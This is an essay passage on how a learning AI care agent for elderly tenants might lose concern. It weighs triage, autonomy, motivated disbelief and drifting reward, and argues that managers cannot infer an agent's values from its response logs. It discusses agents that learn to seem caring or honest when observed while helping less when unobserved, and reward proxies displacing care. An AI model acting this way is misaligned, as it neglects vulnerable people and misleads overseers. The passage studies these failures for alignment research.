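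Oregon's final 2024 guidance uses a lottery to break ties, with chances weighted by the disadvantage of the area where a patient lives. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary*, some members of the public supported this, while others worried about it and asked how hospitals would get the data during a crisis and how the method would work for people without homes. Nebraska also permits a random choice, but only if prognosis, and then a preference for children, do not break the tie.

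A lottery for near ties seems a sensible compromise for the support agent. The agent's figures of 90 and 80 are rough estimates, and if either could easily be off by 10, a coin toss gives Rosa a fair chance at little expected loss. But the association should choose the rule in advance, because an agent that can decide after each call whether to maximise benefit or equalise chances can find a principle to justify almost any refusal.

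### What the agent still owes Rosa

A patient low on the priority list still has a claim to care. Under the Nebraska protocol, patients who don't get intensive care must at least receive symptom relief and psychosocial support. Staff reassess them daily in case their condition or the supply of beds has changed. Hospital leaders decide at least twice a day which priority groups can have intensive care, and open it to more groups as the shortage eases.

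The agent can do much the same for Rosa. It can tell her that nobody can come for two hours, explain which symptoms mean she should call an ambulance, and look for a pharmacy that delivers. It can also talk to her while the warden is with Ines, since it may be able to hold several conversations at once. The shortage of wardens therefore doesn't explain a failure to call her. If a call would bring her 3 points of comfort and have drawbacks worth 1 point, an agent with w = 1 should make it, but one with w = 0.3 would not.

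When the next warden comes on duty at six, the agent should reconsider Rosa's case without waiting for her to press the pendant again, because she may have stopped trying. If a warden is free at six and Rosa still has no tablets at noon, the night's shortage no longer explains the delay.

### When a tenant asks to be left alone

*Paternalism* is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A warden who hides a tenant's cigarettes to protect the tenant's lungs is acting paternalistically. Taking them away because the tenant is smoking beside a neighbour's oxygen cylinder is not paternalism, because the warden is protecting someone else.

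An agent can check that a choice is informed without overriding it. Suppose Walter, who is 84 and takes a blood thinner, bumps his head and refuses to go to hospital. He may not know that the drug makes a slow bleed in the brain more likely. The agent should tell him, and it may ask him to wait while a nurse explains. If he understands the danger and still refuses, forcing him to go would override a competent choice, and asking him again every five minutes until he gives in would in effect do the same. Philosophers often call it soft paternalism to stop someone whose choice is uninformed or involuntary, and hard paternalism to stop someone who knows what they are doing.

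Walter's refusal can affect the agent's decision in two ways. It is evidence about the benefit b, because he probably knows better than the agent how much he would hate a night in hospital. It may also be a reason to hold back even if the agent is sure that going would do him good, because the decision is his to make. A very knowledgeable agent could disregard the refusal if it were only evidence, but if Walter has a right to decide, the agent should accept his refusal however good its predictions become.

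An agent should do less when someone asks for space, if that person understands what they are giving up, is choosing freely, and is mainly risking their own welfare. The agent should also interpret the request narrowly. A tenant who says "stop ringing me in the evenings" is declining company, but probably not help if she collapses. A general request like this no longer applies in acute danger, because she probably didn't have that danger in mind and there may be no time to ask.

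Respect for choice also stops justifying holding back when a person loses capacity, the ability to understand a decision, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Capacity can come and go. An infection may leave an older person confused at midnight and clear-headed two days later, so the agent should act to keep her safe that night and ask her again when she recovers. An unwise choice does not prove that someone lacks capacity, though a sudden reversal of what she has always wanted is a good reason to check. The hardest case is a competent adult who knows that refusing help may be fatal. Many legal systems let such a person refuse even life-saving treatment, and the agent should not assume that grave danger is enough to justify overriding the refusal.

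### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to handle this conflict. Claude should attend to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. If someone decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. When life is at risk, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business deploying it has restricted what it can discuss.

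The constitution also treats caution as a possible failure of care. It warns that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach it that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. A support agent that answered every sad remark with a helpline number would always respond but might help very little. The constitution describes what Anthropic intends and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short.

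When someone asks to be left alone, Claude can use an exercise from the constitution, which is to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask the agent to stop its evening calls. Most find the calls annoying, but 40 are withdrawing because they are depressed. Asking each tenant a single gentle question a week later causes 1 point of annoyance per tenant, or 1,000 in total. If it leads to help worth 50 points for 30 of the depressed tenants, the benefit is 1,500 points, so the question is worth asking. A second question that reached only five more people would add 250 points of benefit and another 1,000 of annoyance. On these figures, the agent should check once and then leave people in peace unless something changes.

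### Sympathy that overrides people's wishes

A more responsive agent does not always care better. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to override others' wishes to make them feel better. It favours slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, or forcing them into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. It also favours stepping in when someone is struggling, even if the struggle is meaningful to them. Most people don't want to do such things, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward, which usually outweighs Sympathy Reward when the two conflict.

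If he is right, an agent built with sympathy alone might respond to Walter's refusal by looking for a way round it. Adding Approval Reward should help, because Walter would resent the agent for tricking him. But restraint that depends on approval may be weak when the agent expects Walter never to find out. So we also can't tell whether an agent has lost concern just from whether it has become more or less responsive. An agent that used to send a warden whenever Walter sounded low, and now asks him first, may be intervening less because it has learned to care about what he wants.

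Another drawback of sympathy, which Byrnes mentions, is that it can favour relief now over a person's later welfare. Constant help can leave someone less able to cope. Suppose Frank rings the agent every night when he feels anxious, and it talks to him until he falls asleep. After some months he has stopped ringing his sister and can't settle without the agent. If each call brings him 5 points of relief that night but adds 8 points of distress later, the calls do him more harm than good.

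The agent shouldn't assume from the number of calls that this is happening to Frank. Some people need help every day and are better off for getting it. Askell and colleagues suggest asking whether the person would, on reflection, endorse the reliance. They want Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The agent might suggest that Frank ring his sister first on two nights a week, and it could check how he sleeps. This could easily take more work at first than answering him. If the agent stops answering "for his independence" without his agreement and never finds out how he is, it has no evidence that he is becoming more independent.

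### Good reasons as excuses

"I was prioritising" can be a true explanation of what happened on Rosa's night and an excuse the next night. Because someone else is nearly always worse off, an agent can use this reason for almost any refusal. An ASPR TRACIE template uses the term *implicit triage* for a clinician who thinks a treatment inappropriate in the circumstances and withholds it without explaining this to the patient or family. One example is a doctor who doesn't put an elderly patient on a ventilator and says it "wouldn't help" when the prognosis is unknown. The template warns that such decisions are often open to bias, especially about age.

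To support the claim, the manager needs a record from the time of the decision. For Rosa, it should show how many warden hours were available, which other tenants were waiting, the estimates for each of them and when her next check was due. The Oregon Administrative Code's *Hospital Requirements During Emergency Impacting Standard of Care* similarly requires hospitals to record each triaged patient's care preferences, priority and clinical outcome, and to tell the patient how they reached the decision. The manager should also compare the agent's account with records that the agent doesn't write, such as the wardens' rota. If the rota shows that a second warden spent the night without a call, Rosa did not lose out to Ines and Frank.

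An agent's claim that it held back out of respect for someone's autonomy is harder to check, because the evidence may be a remark that only the agent heard. A tenant who snaps "leave me alone" on a bad afternoon in March has not refused all help in October. An agent that finds her distress unpleasant also has a motive to believe she wants to be alone.

A credible record would include the tenant's words and their date, what she knew about the risks, what her request covered, and when the agent last confirmed it with her. Members of the Oregon Health Authority's committee similarly recommended that hospitals establish patients' wishes before an emergency where possible and confirm them before triage begins. A warden or relative could occasionally ask the tenant whether the agent had understood her correctly. The manager could also run controlled tests that remove the shortage or have the tenant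 withdraw her request.

The record should also include requests that make work for the agent. If it promptly honours every request for fewer calls but keeps forgetting requests for more, respect for autonomy explains only the first behaviour. Extra calls may use scarce time, so it is fairer to look at requests that take a little effort but no warden hours, such as ringing back at nine or reading a hospital letter aloud. An agent that respects people's choices should honour these as reliably as requests that let it do less.

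## How can a learning agent lose concern?

Unlike shortages and requests, a loss of concern may leave no record that a manager can check, so it helps to know how one could come about. A brain-like agent, which keeps learning from rewards as long as it runs, could lose concern in several ways. Some are only theoretical, inferred from how such an agent would learn. Psychologists have observed others in people, though the evidence is more mixed than it first appeared.

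### A signal that fades

The reward signal might weaken. In Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward scales with the size of a burst of bodily arousal. The fiftieth alarm of the month may produce a smaller burst than the first. If the burst shrank by 2% with every alarm, the signal would fall to about 40% of its original strength after 45 alarms.

The circuit is a hypothesis, and the claim that the burst shrinks with repetition is a further assumption. In an artificial agent, the shrinking would also be a design choice, since programmers could write a reward function that responds the same way to the thousandth alarm as to the first.

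A weaker reaction can also reflect less surprise rather than less concern. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. A fully expected penalty leaves no gap, so the agent learns nothing more from it. But the agent still counts that penalty when it compares plans. An agent that no longer seems startled by a familiar tenant's crying may be just as ready to send someone.

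### A desire that stops predicting reward

The agent's learned desire to help lasts only while it predicts reward. Suppose the agent sends a warden to a tenant, but the warden's report never comes back. The tenant is relieved, but the agent doesn't find out and gets no reward.

An agent with a simple learning rule might, after each visit, move the value it places on the tenant being all right one tenth of the way towards the reward it received. If the value starts at 1 and the reward is always 0, the value is 0.9 after one visit, 0.81 after two and 0.39 after nine. If the care weight w follows this value, it falls from 1 to about 0.4 over those nine visits, even though the agent helped every time, the wardens did good work and nobody changed the reward code.

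An agent could similarly stop caring about suffering that it knows about but does not witness. *Social drives 1* illustrates the problem with a spider. A reward function can penalise the sight of a big spider, but it cannot directly detect one that is nearby and out of view. A learner will at first avoid hidden spiders too, because they resemble visible ones, but it will eventually learn that they bring no penalty. It could then avoid the penalty for a visible spider by closing its eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this problem because it generalises before the reward signal as well as after it, so merely believing a spider is near produces a real penalty.

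A badly designed agent whose reward function responded only to the sound of crying would lack that protection. It might learn that a tenant who cries with the microphone off does not matter. A fairly clear remedy, in principle, is to make the reward depend on what the agent believes about the tenant. But the agent's beliefs would then matter much more, which creates other problems.

### Five ways to avoid the signal

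Ignoring a suffering tenant can end the agent's discomfort as well as helping her can, and it usually takes less work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes people as constantly deciding, without quite noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out. He thinks the decision depends substantially on which option feels better. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering, each of which a person may have a motive to bring about:

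1. **Not attending.** The support agent stops listening to the audio from a flat where someone often cries.
2. **Attending without seeing a person.** It handles the crying as a recurring equipment ticket.
3. **Seeing an enemy.** A tenant who swears at the agent becomes an opponent, whose suffering no longer feels bad and may feel good.
4. **Seeing someone as unimportant.** Sympathy for the tenant continues, but at a lower strength.
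5. **Believing that the person is fine.** The agent concludes that she was exaggerating.

Designers might be able to block the third route by permanently fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", as Byrnes suggests. He worries, though, that leaving out a major human emotion could make an agent worse at simulating what people feel.

He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his explanation is Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate and admired by others. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention against their will, and love and a general interest in other people probably help. An agent with only Sympathy Reward would have none of these to keep its attention on someone who is suffering. Strengthening its sympathy would give it more reason to help but also more reason to look away.

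People avoid others' suffering in roughly these ways. *Empathy*, a 2014 review by Zaki, describes three strategies: choosing which situations to enter, directing attention, and reinterpreting what one sees. In one experiment in the review, a researcher put an unstaffed charity table in a busy university walkway. Passers-by kept further away when the table displayed a picture of a suffering child than when it displayed a picture of a healthy one. In another, people who expected empathising with a sufferer to exhaust them were more likely to deny that the sufferer had a complex inner life, which resembles the second route.

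### The collapse of compassion

An agent responsible for two hundred tenants has more suffering to avoid than an agent responsible for one. Researchers use the term *collapse of compassion* for people feeling less for many victims than for one, or at least no more. The cause may be a limit of human emotion, which responds to individuals and does not add them up. *Compassion Fade* describes a version of this explanation in which the positive feeling that draws people towards someone in need weakens as the number in need grows. Alternatively, people may expect a crowd's suffering to be too much for them and so keep themselves from feeling it.

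*Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) tested the second explanation by showing students pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur. In the first experiment, half of the 120 students expected to be asked later how much they would donate. Students who did not expect the question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it felt no more compassion for eight than for one, and if anything slightly less.

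In the second experiment, 60 students who expected a donation request moved a slider for a minute to record how upset they were. Only those who reported being good at managing their emotions were less upset about larger groups. Their distress about those groups stayed low throughout, whereas one would expect it to surge and then subside if they had felt it and then suppressed it. In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel. Among students told to stay detached, distress grew over the minute for one child but stayed flat for eight. Among the others, it grew in both cases.

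If an agent worked like this, a manager who searched its internal records for discomfort followed by suppression might find nothing, because the agent would have prevented the discomfort from arising.

However, a later study did not reproduce the first experiment's effect. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment online with 1,177 people and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been told to expect a donation question. The instruction may have failed, since 59% of those who had been told nothing about donating expected a request anyway, and a third of those who had been told about it did not. But the effect did not appear when participants were sorted by what they expected, either. Hagman and colleagues did not rerun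 the other two experiments, and they say that their result does not refute the whole account. The account now rests mostly on those two experiments, which are small.

Other work also complicates the idea that people avoid empathy when it is demanding. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025), 296 people repeatedly chose between sharing the feelings of whoever was in a photograph and describing their appearance. They chose to share feelings 34% of the time for individuals and 53% for groups. The single faces were neutral and the groups nearly so, so the study is better evidence about the effort of empathy than about its pain. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy participants rated empathising as harder work than describing, but their ratings did not predict how often they chose to empathise. *Is damage to the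 ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* likewise found no significant link between choice and ratings of effort or unpleasantness, although its sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

People certainly turn away from others' feelings at times, but it is much less certain that they do so because they find empathy burdensome. A designer should treat motivated avoidance as a real risk for an agent that finds suffering unpleasant, but shouldn't assume that the risk must grow with the number of tenants.

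### When other rewards take over

Another reward can also outweigh the agent's sympathy, even when that sympathy is as strong as ever. Suppose the housing association starts rewarding the agent for finishing calls within five minutes. Staying on the line with a lonely tenant for twenty minutes earns 3 points of Sympathy Reward, and finishing on time earns 4 points for speed, so the agent learns to end the call. Its care weight has fallen even though its sympathy has not, because the tenant now counts for less relative to the agent's other aims.

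The speed target might reflect a real need. If other tenants are waiting, a shorter call may be good triage, in which case the change is recalibration. If the agent hurries just as much when the queue is empty, it is hurrying to improve its score.

A desire for approval can displace concern less visibly. Byrnes imagines an agent that wants the approval of a man named Hugh. Hugh may express approval after honest work on some occasions and after flattery on others. The agent is likely to learn to seek expressions of approval, since they are all that these occasions have in common. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because appearances affect people's immediate reactions. He doubts that designers could avoid this problem by relying on the agent to learn real goodness first.

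The same reasoning applies to care. If the manager reads transcripts and praises kind wording, the agent may learn to sound kinder while it sends fewer wardens. It is unclear whether it would still help at night, when it expects nobody to read the transcript. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether motives that develop from approval can survive without some chance of getting caught. He now thinks they can, but only in the right kind of setup. This is all theory, and he presents much of it as provisional.

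### "She was exaggerating"

An agent that takes the fifth route may still send help to everyone it believes to be in trouble, but it has come to believe that hardly anyone is. If asked whether it cares about the tenants, it can say yes, and this may be true if caring refers only to the care weight.

Byrnes's account suggests how such a belief could form. He points out that people can get a reward just from having a thought, as when someone realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. Relief could presumably arrive the same way, for instance when the agent decides that a tenant's crying is only the television. If relief strengthens the thought just before it, the agent will think of the television explanation a little sooner next time and have less reason to keep listening.

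The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Zaki emphasises that people can have goals about their emotions, and strategies for pursuing them, without being aware of either. Since some sufferers do exaggerate, an observer who wants to avoid empathy can plausibly believe that this sufferer is exaggerating too.

The review includes evidence that motives affect such judgements. In a 1962 experiment, people led to feel responsible for giving someone electric shocks judged the shocks less painful than people who felt no responsibility did. In another experiment, observers who expected to keep watching a victim receive shocks thought worse of the victim than observers who expected to stop watching. Samad's *Conveniently pessimistic* reports an online experiment on charitable giving in which people could use an ambiguous situation to adopt beliefs that excused selfishness and still think of themselves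 as altruistic. These studies show that motivated disbelief is possible, but they concern people, mostly in brief encounters with strangers, so they don't show how quickly it would develop in an agent over a year.

An observer can accept that the distress is real and still hold a convenient belief about it. According to Zaki, observers may decide that sufferers brought their troubles on themselves or deserve them, or that the suffering is on balance a good thing. The support agent might decide that a bad night will teach Frank to cope alone. In the rule for helping, this belief lowers the benefit b and leaves p unchanged.

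An agent can reach a biased conclusion without misreporting any evidence. Suppose it has 100 ambiguous recordings, half of them from tenants in distress, and it classifies a recording correctly 80% of the time on each listening. If it listens to each recording once, it identifies 40 of the 50 tenants in distress. Now suppose it accepts "she's fine" after one listening, but accepts "she's in distress" only if a second listening gives the same answer. If its errors on the two listenings are independent, it identifies only 32.

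| | Listens once to every recording | Listens again only after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Real distress identified | 40 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| False alarms | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Recordings judged to show distress | 50 | 34 |

After a year, the agent could sincerely report that only a third of such recordings involve real distress, and it could produce the recordings it had relied on. If false alarms did a great deal of harm, a caring agent might also demand a second listening before acting. This demand becomes motivated disbelief when the agent double-checks bad news because it is unpleasant or creates work.

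One objection is that a capable agent should see through its own excuses. Byrnes, discussing a different mechanism, says that errors of belief are unlikely to last long in a smart AGI. That seems right where the agent learns the facts that would correct it, but an agent that has stopped sending anyone rarely learns them. Motivated disbelief is therefore likely to last longest where feedback is poorest, because intelligence alone can't supply the missing feedback.

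### Would it help to freeze the agent's values?

An engineer might want the agent to be able to discover that an alarm was unreliable but never come to care less about the person who pressed it. This would require fixing what the agent values while letting it go on learning facts about its tenants. Byrnes explains why this is difficult with what he calls the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. He uses "visceral reaction" to mean the immediate sense of good or bad that a thought carries for the agent and that influences what it wants to do. The agent acquires these reactions from labels, which are signals that mark situations as good or bad.

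An agent that keeps updating its reactions will eventually meet situations where its labels no longer match what the designers meant. Suppose the labels for distress are based on the sound of a tenant's voice. They work well at first, because frightened tenants usually sound frightened. Then several people move in who have flat, quiet voices because of illness. The system labels their calls as calm, and with each call the agent learns to react less to people who may be terrified.

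If the designers stop updating the agent's reactions after three months, that error can't build up. But the agent's understanding of the world keeps changing, and its old reactions may no longer be linked to the events they were meant for. In its third month, the agent may have had a single concept of a call for help, with a strong reaction attached. By its twelfth, it may sort events into dozens of finer categories, such as a slow fall or a missed dose, and hardly use the original concept. The frozen reaction would be as strong as ever, but what happens to actual tenants would rarely trigger it.

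The *value drift dilemma* is whether designers should lock in some of an agent's values, such as that torture is bad. If they don't, they can't predict what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth and make the agent brittle. A support agent could face this dilemma on a small scale. The agent that learned to ask Walter before sending a warden was responding less often and treating him better. If its values had been fixed in its first month, it might still be sending wardens whenever he sounded low.

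The learning that lets an agent recalibrate also lets its concern erode. Keeping facts and values apart would not completely solve this problem, even if engineers could do it perfectly. An agent with a fixed aversion to others' suffering could still change its beliefs, and it would always have a motive to believe that nobody was suffering.

Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, and he describes repeatedly cycling through the approaches and rejecting each one. He now regards the dilemmas as unavoidable, and thinks humanity would face them in the future even if nobody could build AGI. If forced to choose, he tentatively prefers to let the updates continue and leave values mostly unlocked, as already happens with people. He also hopes that an AGI would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

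He is thinking of a superintelligence that might transform the world. A support agent in one housing association should face much slower changes, so its developers could reasonably freeze its reactions for a few months at a time and review the labels before each update. Foresight might also help such an agent. If it wanted to go on caring, it could notice that a speed target was making it cut calls short and ask the manager to change the target. It would be less likely to notice motivated disbelief, because it would think it had learned that its tenants exaggerate.

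## Why can a falling response rate not settle the matter?

A manager reading the log can't judge such an agent any better than the agent can judge itself. The agent could ignore the same alarm either because it has learned the truth about its tenants or because it has come to care less about them.

Suppose two agents started out believing that 20% of disturbances are real crises, each with a care weight of 1. As before, a visit gains 10 points if the crisis is real and loses 2 points either way, and tenants are three times as likely to press the pendant in a crisis as otherwise. Over the year, agent A has learned that the base rate is 4%, and its care weight is still 1. Agent B still believes the base rate is 20%, but its care weight has fallen to 0.4.

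| | Believed base rate | w | p after an alarm | w × p × b | Cost | Does it send someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, first month | 20% | 1 | 43% | 4.3 | 2 | Yes |
| Agent A, a year later | 4% | 1 | 11% | 1.1 | 2 | No |
| Agent B, a year later | 20% | 0.4 | 43% | 1.7 | 2 | No |

Suppose Agent A does not respond to a tenant because it thinks she is probably fine, while Agent B thinks there is a 43% chance that she is in trouble and still does not respond. The log entry is the same in both cases.

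It helps to restate the rule in terms of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is how many times more likely the signal is in a real crisis than otherwise, which for the pendant is 3. An agent that follows the rule for helping should respond when the likelihood ratio exceeds

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (c / (w × b − c))

The first factor is the odds against a crisis before the signal arrives. The second is the loss from a wasted visit divided by the net gain from a needed one, as the agent weighs it. If w × b is less than c, the agent won't help even when it is certain. In the first month the threshold was 4 × 2/8 = 1, which the pendant easily passed. The threshold is now 24 × 2/8 = 6 for agent A and 4 × 2/2 = 4 for agent B.

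The two thresholds differ slightly, and agent B, which cares less, has the lower one. If an alarm comes with a faint noise that brings the likelihood ratio to 5, agent B sends a warden and agent A does not. Agent B therefore responds more often, so comparing response rates would give the wrong answer about which agent cares more.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

*Signal detection theory*, a standard way of describing such decisions in psychology, assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Real crises usually give more evidence than other disturbances, but the two ranges overlap, so any observer will make mistakes. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) distinguishes an observer's *sensitivity*, its ability to tell the two kinds of event apart, from its *criterion*, the amount of evidence it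 requires before it reports a crisis. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from each kind of event, measured in standard deviations.

Like the threshold above, the criterion that earns the most reward is the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of payoffs. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a criterion is optimal only for a particular goal. Agent B's threshold of 4 is optimal for an agent with a care weight of 0.4, so the manager will not find a mistake in its reasoning, even though its goal has gone wrong.

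Falling response rates are hard to interpret in psychology too. People who watch for rare targets, such as a small jump in the hand of a clock, detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers have often taken this to mean that sensitivity declines. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion would also lower the detection rate, so researchers can't tell from the rate alone which has changed. False alarms can help distinguish the two, because lower sensitivity produces fewer detections and more false alarms, while a stricter criterion produces fewer of both.

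The next table applies this to the agents, assuming they judge disturbances by sound and start with a d′ of 2. The last row shows an agent whose beliefs and concern are unchanged but whose failing microphone has halved its sensitivity.

| | d′ | Threshold | Real crises answered | Other disturbances answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Agent A | 2 | 6 | 54% | 3% |
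| Agent B | 2 | 4 | 62% | 5% |
| Failing microphone | 1 | 1 | 69% | 31% |

So a manager who counts wasted visits as well as missed crises can recognise the microphone problem, but only if someone finds out about the crises that nobody attended. And if the agent rarely made wasted visits to begin with, that count can't fall much, a difficulty that Skinner and Giesbrecht also describe in laboratory tasks.

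Even perfect counts would not separate A from B, because both have become stricter. An observer's criterion depends on both its beliefs and its values. *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence* reports an experiment in which beliefs changed. The average criterion was −0.03 when a cue indicated that a target was likely and 0.70 when it indicated that a target was unlikely, where higher means stricter, with no detectable difference in sensitivity. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) gives an example in which values change. Someone in a dark room presses a button whenever a faint light appears. When the experimenter introduces a large fine for each missed light, the person presses more often, with more correct reports and more false ones, but is no better at seeing the light.

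Agents A and B at least differ for signals with a likelihood ratio between 4 and 6. Other pairs never differ at all. Each of these agents has a threshold of exactly 6:

| Believed base rate | Care weight |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.83 |
| 4% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.33 |

As long as the drawbacks and benefits of a visit stay the same, the four agents will respond identically to every sound in the building, even though the first now cares nearly twice as much as it did at the start and the last has lost two thirds of its concern. More data of the same kind will not help, because a longer log only gives a more precise estimate of the threshold of 6.

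This matters when conditions change, though it wouldn't if the manager only wanted to predict next month's visits under the same conditions. If several frail tenants move in and the true base rate returns to 20%, agent A should start answering again once it learns this. Agent B already believes the rate is 20%, so the news won't change what it does.

### Can we infer what an agent wants from what it does?

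*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the use of machine learning to infer an agent's objective from its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares it to revealed preference, the idea in economics that a shopper's purchases show what the shopper wants. The manager's problem also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in a general form.

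According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone do not determine both what someone wants and what they believe, so researchers have to assume one to estimate the other. With professional tennis players, for instance, researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win, then use the choice of serve to estimate what the server believes about the chances of winning with each one. More commonly, they assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and infer their preferences. The manager can't safely make either assumption, because whether the agent still cares is what the manager is trying to find out, and the agent's beliefs may be wrong for any of the reasons already described.

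That result lets the observer assume that the agent chooses sensibly, given its beliefs and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They divide an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and blunders. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

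The support agent's record, for example, fits an agent that wants its tenants to be safe and plans fairly well. It also fits one that wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit, and one that wants the tenants to suffer but plans so badly that it always picks the action that serves this aim worst. Watching the agent in more situations does not rule out any of these. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains.

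If we measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, the malicious bungler is about as simple as the kind version, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. This is surprising, since most people would reject the malicious bungler as absurdly complicated. The theory that the agent acts from habit is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would think reasonable is considerably more complex, because it has to specify exactly how and when the agent errs.

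I think the theorem limits us less in practice than it might seem to, because people judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. A manager can make such assumptions too, but should say what they are. Inferring a care weight from an agent's choices, for example, requires assuming that the agent approximately follows the rule for helping. Every behavioural test needs some assumption like this, including tests that vary the cost of a visit.

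The assumption could be wrong in ordinary ways. For example, an agent might give tonight's effort far too much weight compared with tomorrow's harm, and so look uncaring when it is short-sighted. Many people discount the future unevenly in roughly this way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for agents that do, an observer generally can't learn enough about the reward function from behaviour to work out the best policy.

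An engineer also has evidence that the theorem leaves out, such as the reward code and the training history. In a brain-like agent, this evidence would be only partial, since the agent's learned desires can drift from the code that first produced them.

### Distaste or mistaken belief?

Economists have faced a similar question about employers. Suppose an employer offers lower wages to one group than to another with identical applications. In Gary Becker's 1957 account, the employer dislikes dealing with the group and will give up money to avoid it. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*. In accounts by Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow from the early 1970s, the employer has no such dislike but can't observe each applicant's productivity, so the employer relies on the group's average. This is *statistical discrimination*. Phelps took the difference between groups as given, whereas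 Arrow showed that employers' expectations could create that difference. Agent B resembles Becker's employer, and agent A resembles the employer who relies on averages.

To tell the two apart, economists often use an *outcome test*, which compares decisions with what actually happened. If two groups of workers are equally productive but one gets lower offers, economists using the test attribute the gap to taste, meaning dislike of that group. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that this inference holds only if the employer's beliefs are accurate. An employer who wrongly thinks the group is less productive will make the same lower offers without disliking it. Of the 105 papers on discrimination they reviewed from leading economics journals, fewer than 7% tested for inaccurate beliefs.

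A manager who used an outcome test could misjudge either agent. If an audit found that the true base rate was 20%, the manager would calculate that an agent with w = 1 should be answering these alarms, and that silence implies a care weight below about 0.47. That conclusion would be right about B but wrong about A, which is honestly miscalibrated. If the audit instead found a base rate of 4%, silence would be the right policy for a caring agent, and the manager would clear both agents, even though B reached the right decision only because its lack of concern happened to offset its outdated belief.

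Bohren and colleagues tested their argument with an online hiring experiment. They asked 589 "workers" in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions, and then 577 "employers" made wage offers based on short profiles. The employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than Americans, on offers averaging a little over 30 cents. The Americans had done slightly better, by 0.65 of a question, though the difference was not statistically significant. An outcome test would have found a prejudice against Americans. But when asked what they expected, the employers predicted that the Indian workers would get 2.72 more questions right. That mistaken belief was more than enough to explain the wage gap.

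They then told the employers each group's true average score and asked for another round of offers. The premium for Indian workers fell by about half. Bohren and colleagues suggest using this step to detect beliefs that disguise a dislike, because someone who was merely misinformed should change course when corrected, but someone whose belief served as cover probably won't. The correction also lowered women's offers relative to men's, because employers had underestimated how far women trailed men on the task.

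The method assumes that someone has measured the truth reliably and equally well for each group. Bohren and colleagues mention evidence that minority baseball pitchers change how they pitch because they expect unfair umpires, which makes their recorded performance look worse. Neglected tenants may also change how they use the pendant, which would distort the base rate the manager wants to report. The method also assumes that people believe the correction and act on it for the right reason. The employers might have adjusted their offers because they guessed what the experimenters wanted, and nobody asked them about their beliefs again.

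With the support agent, the usefulness of a correction depends on the true base rate. If the rate is 20% and the manager can convince both agents of this, agent A's threshold returns to 1 and it starts answering again, while agent B stays silent, so the manager can easily tell them apart. But if the rate is 4%, agent A has nothing to learn, and agent B's threshold rises to 24, which gives it another reason to stay silent. Accurate information therefore exposes a loss of concern only if the agent's silence was a mistake. If silence is correct, the manager has to change something else, such as the stakes.

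It is hard to tell why an agent refuses the correction. The agent may be protecting a belief that saves it trouble, as in the motivated disbelief described earlier, or it may have good reason to distrust figures from an association that wants to cut its wage bill.

Another method in Bohren and colleagues, giving evaluators more signals of the same kind about each candidate, doesn't carry over to alarms. A worker's productivity is a quantity, and an employer who sees enough reviews will know it almost exactly, so any remaining difference in treatment must come from taste. But an emergency is either real or not, and each additional cry multiplies the odds that it is real by the same amount for every agent, and two agents with the same threshold will reach it at the same cry.

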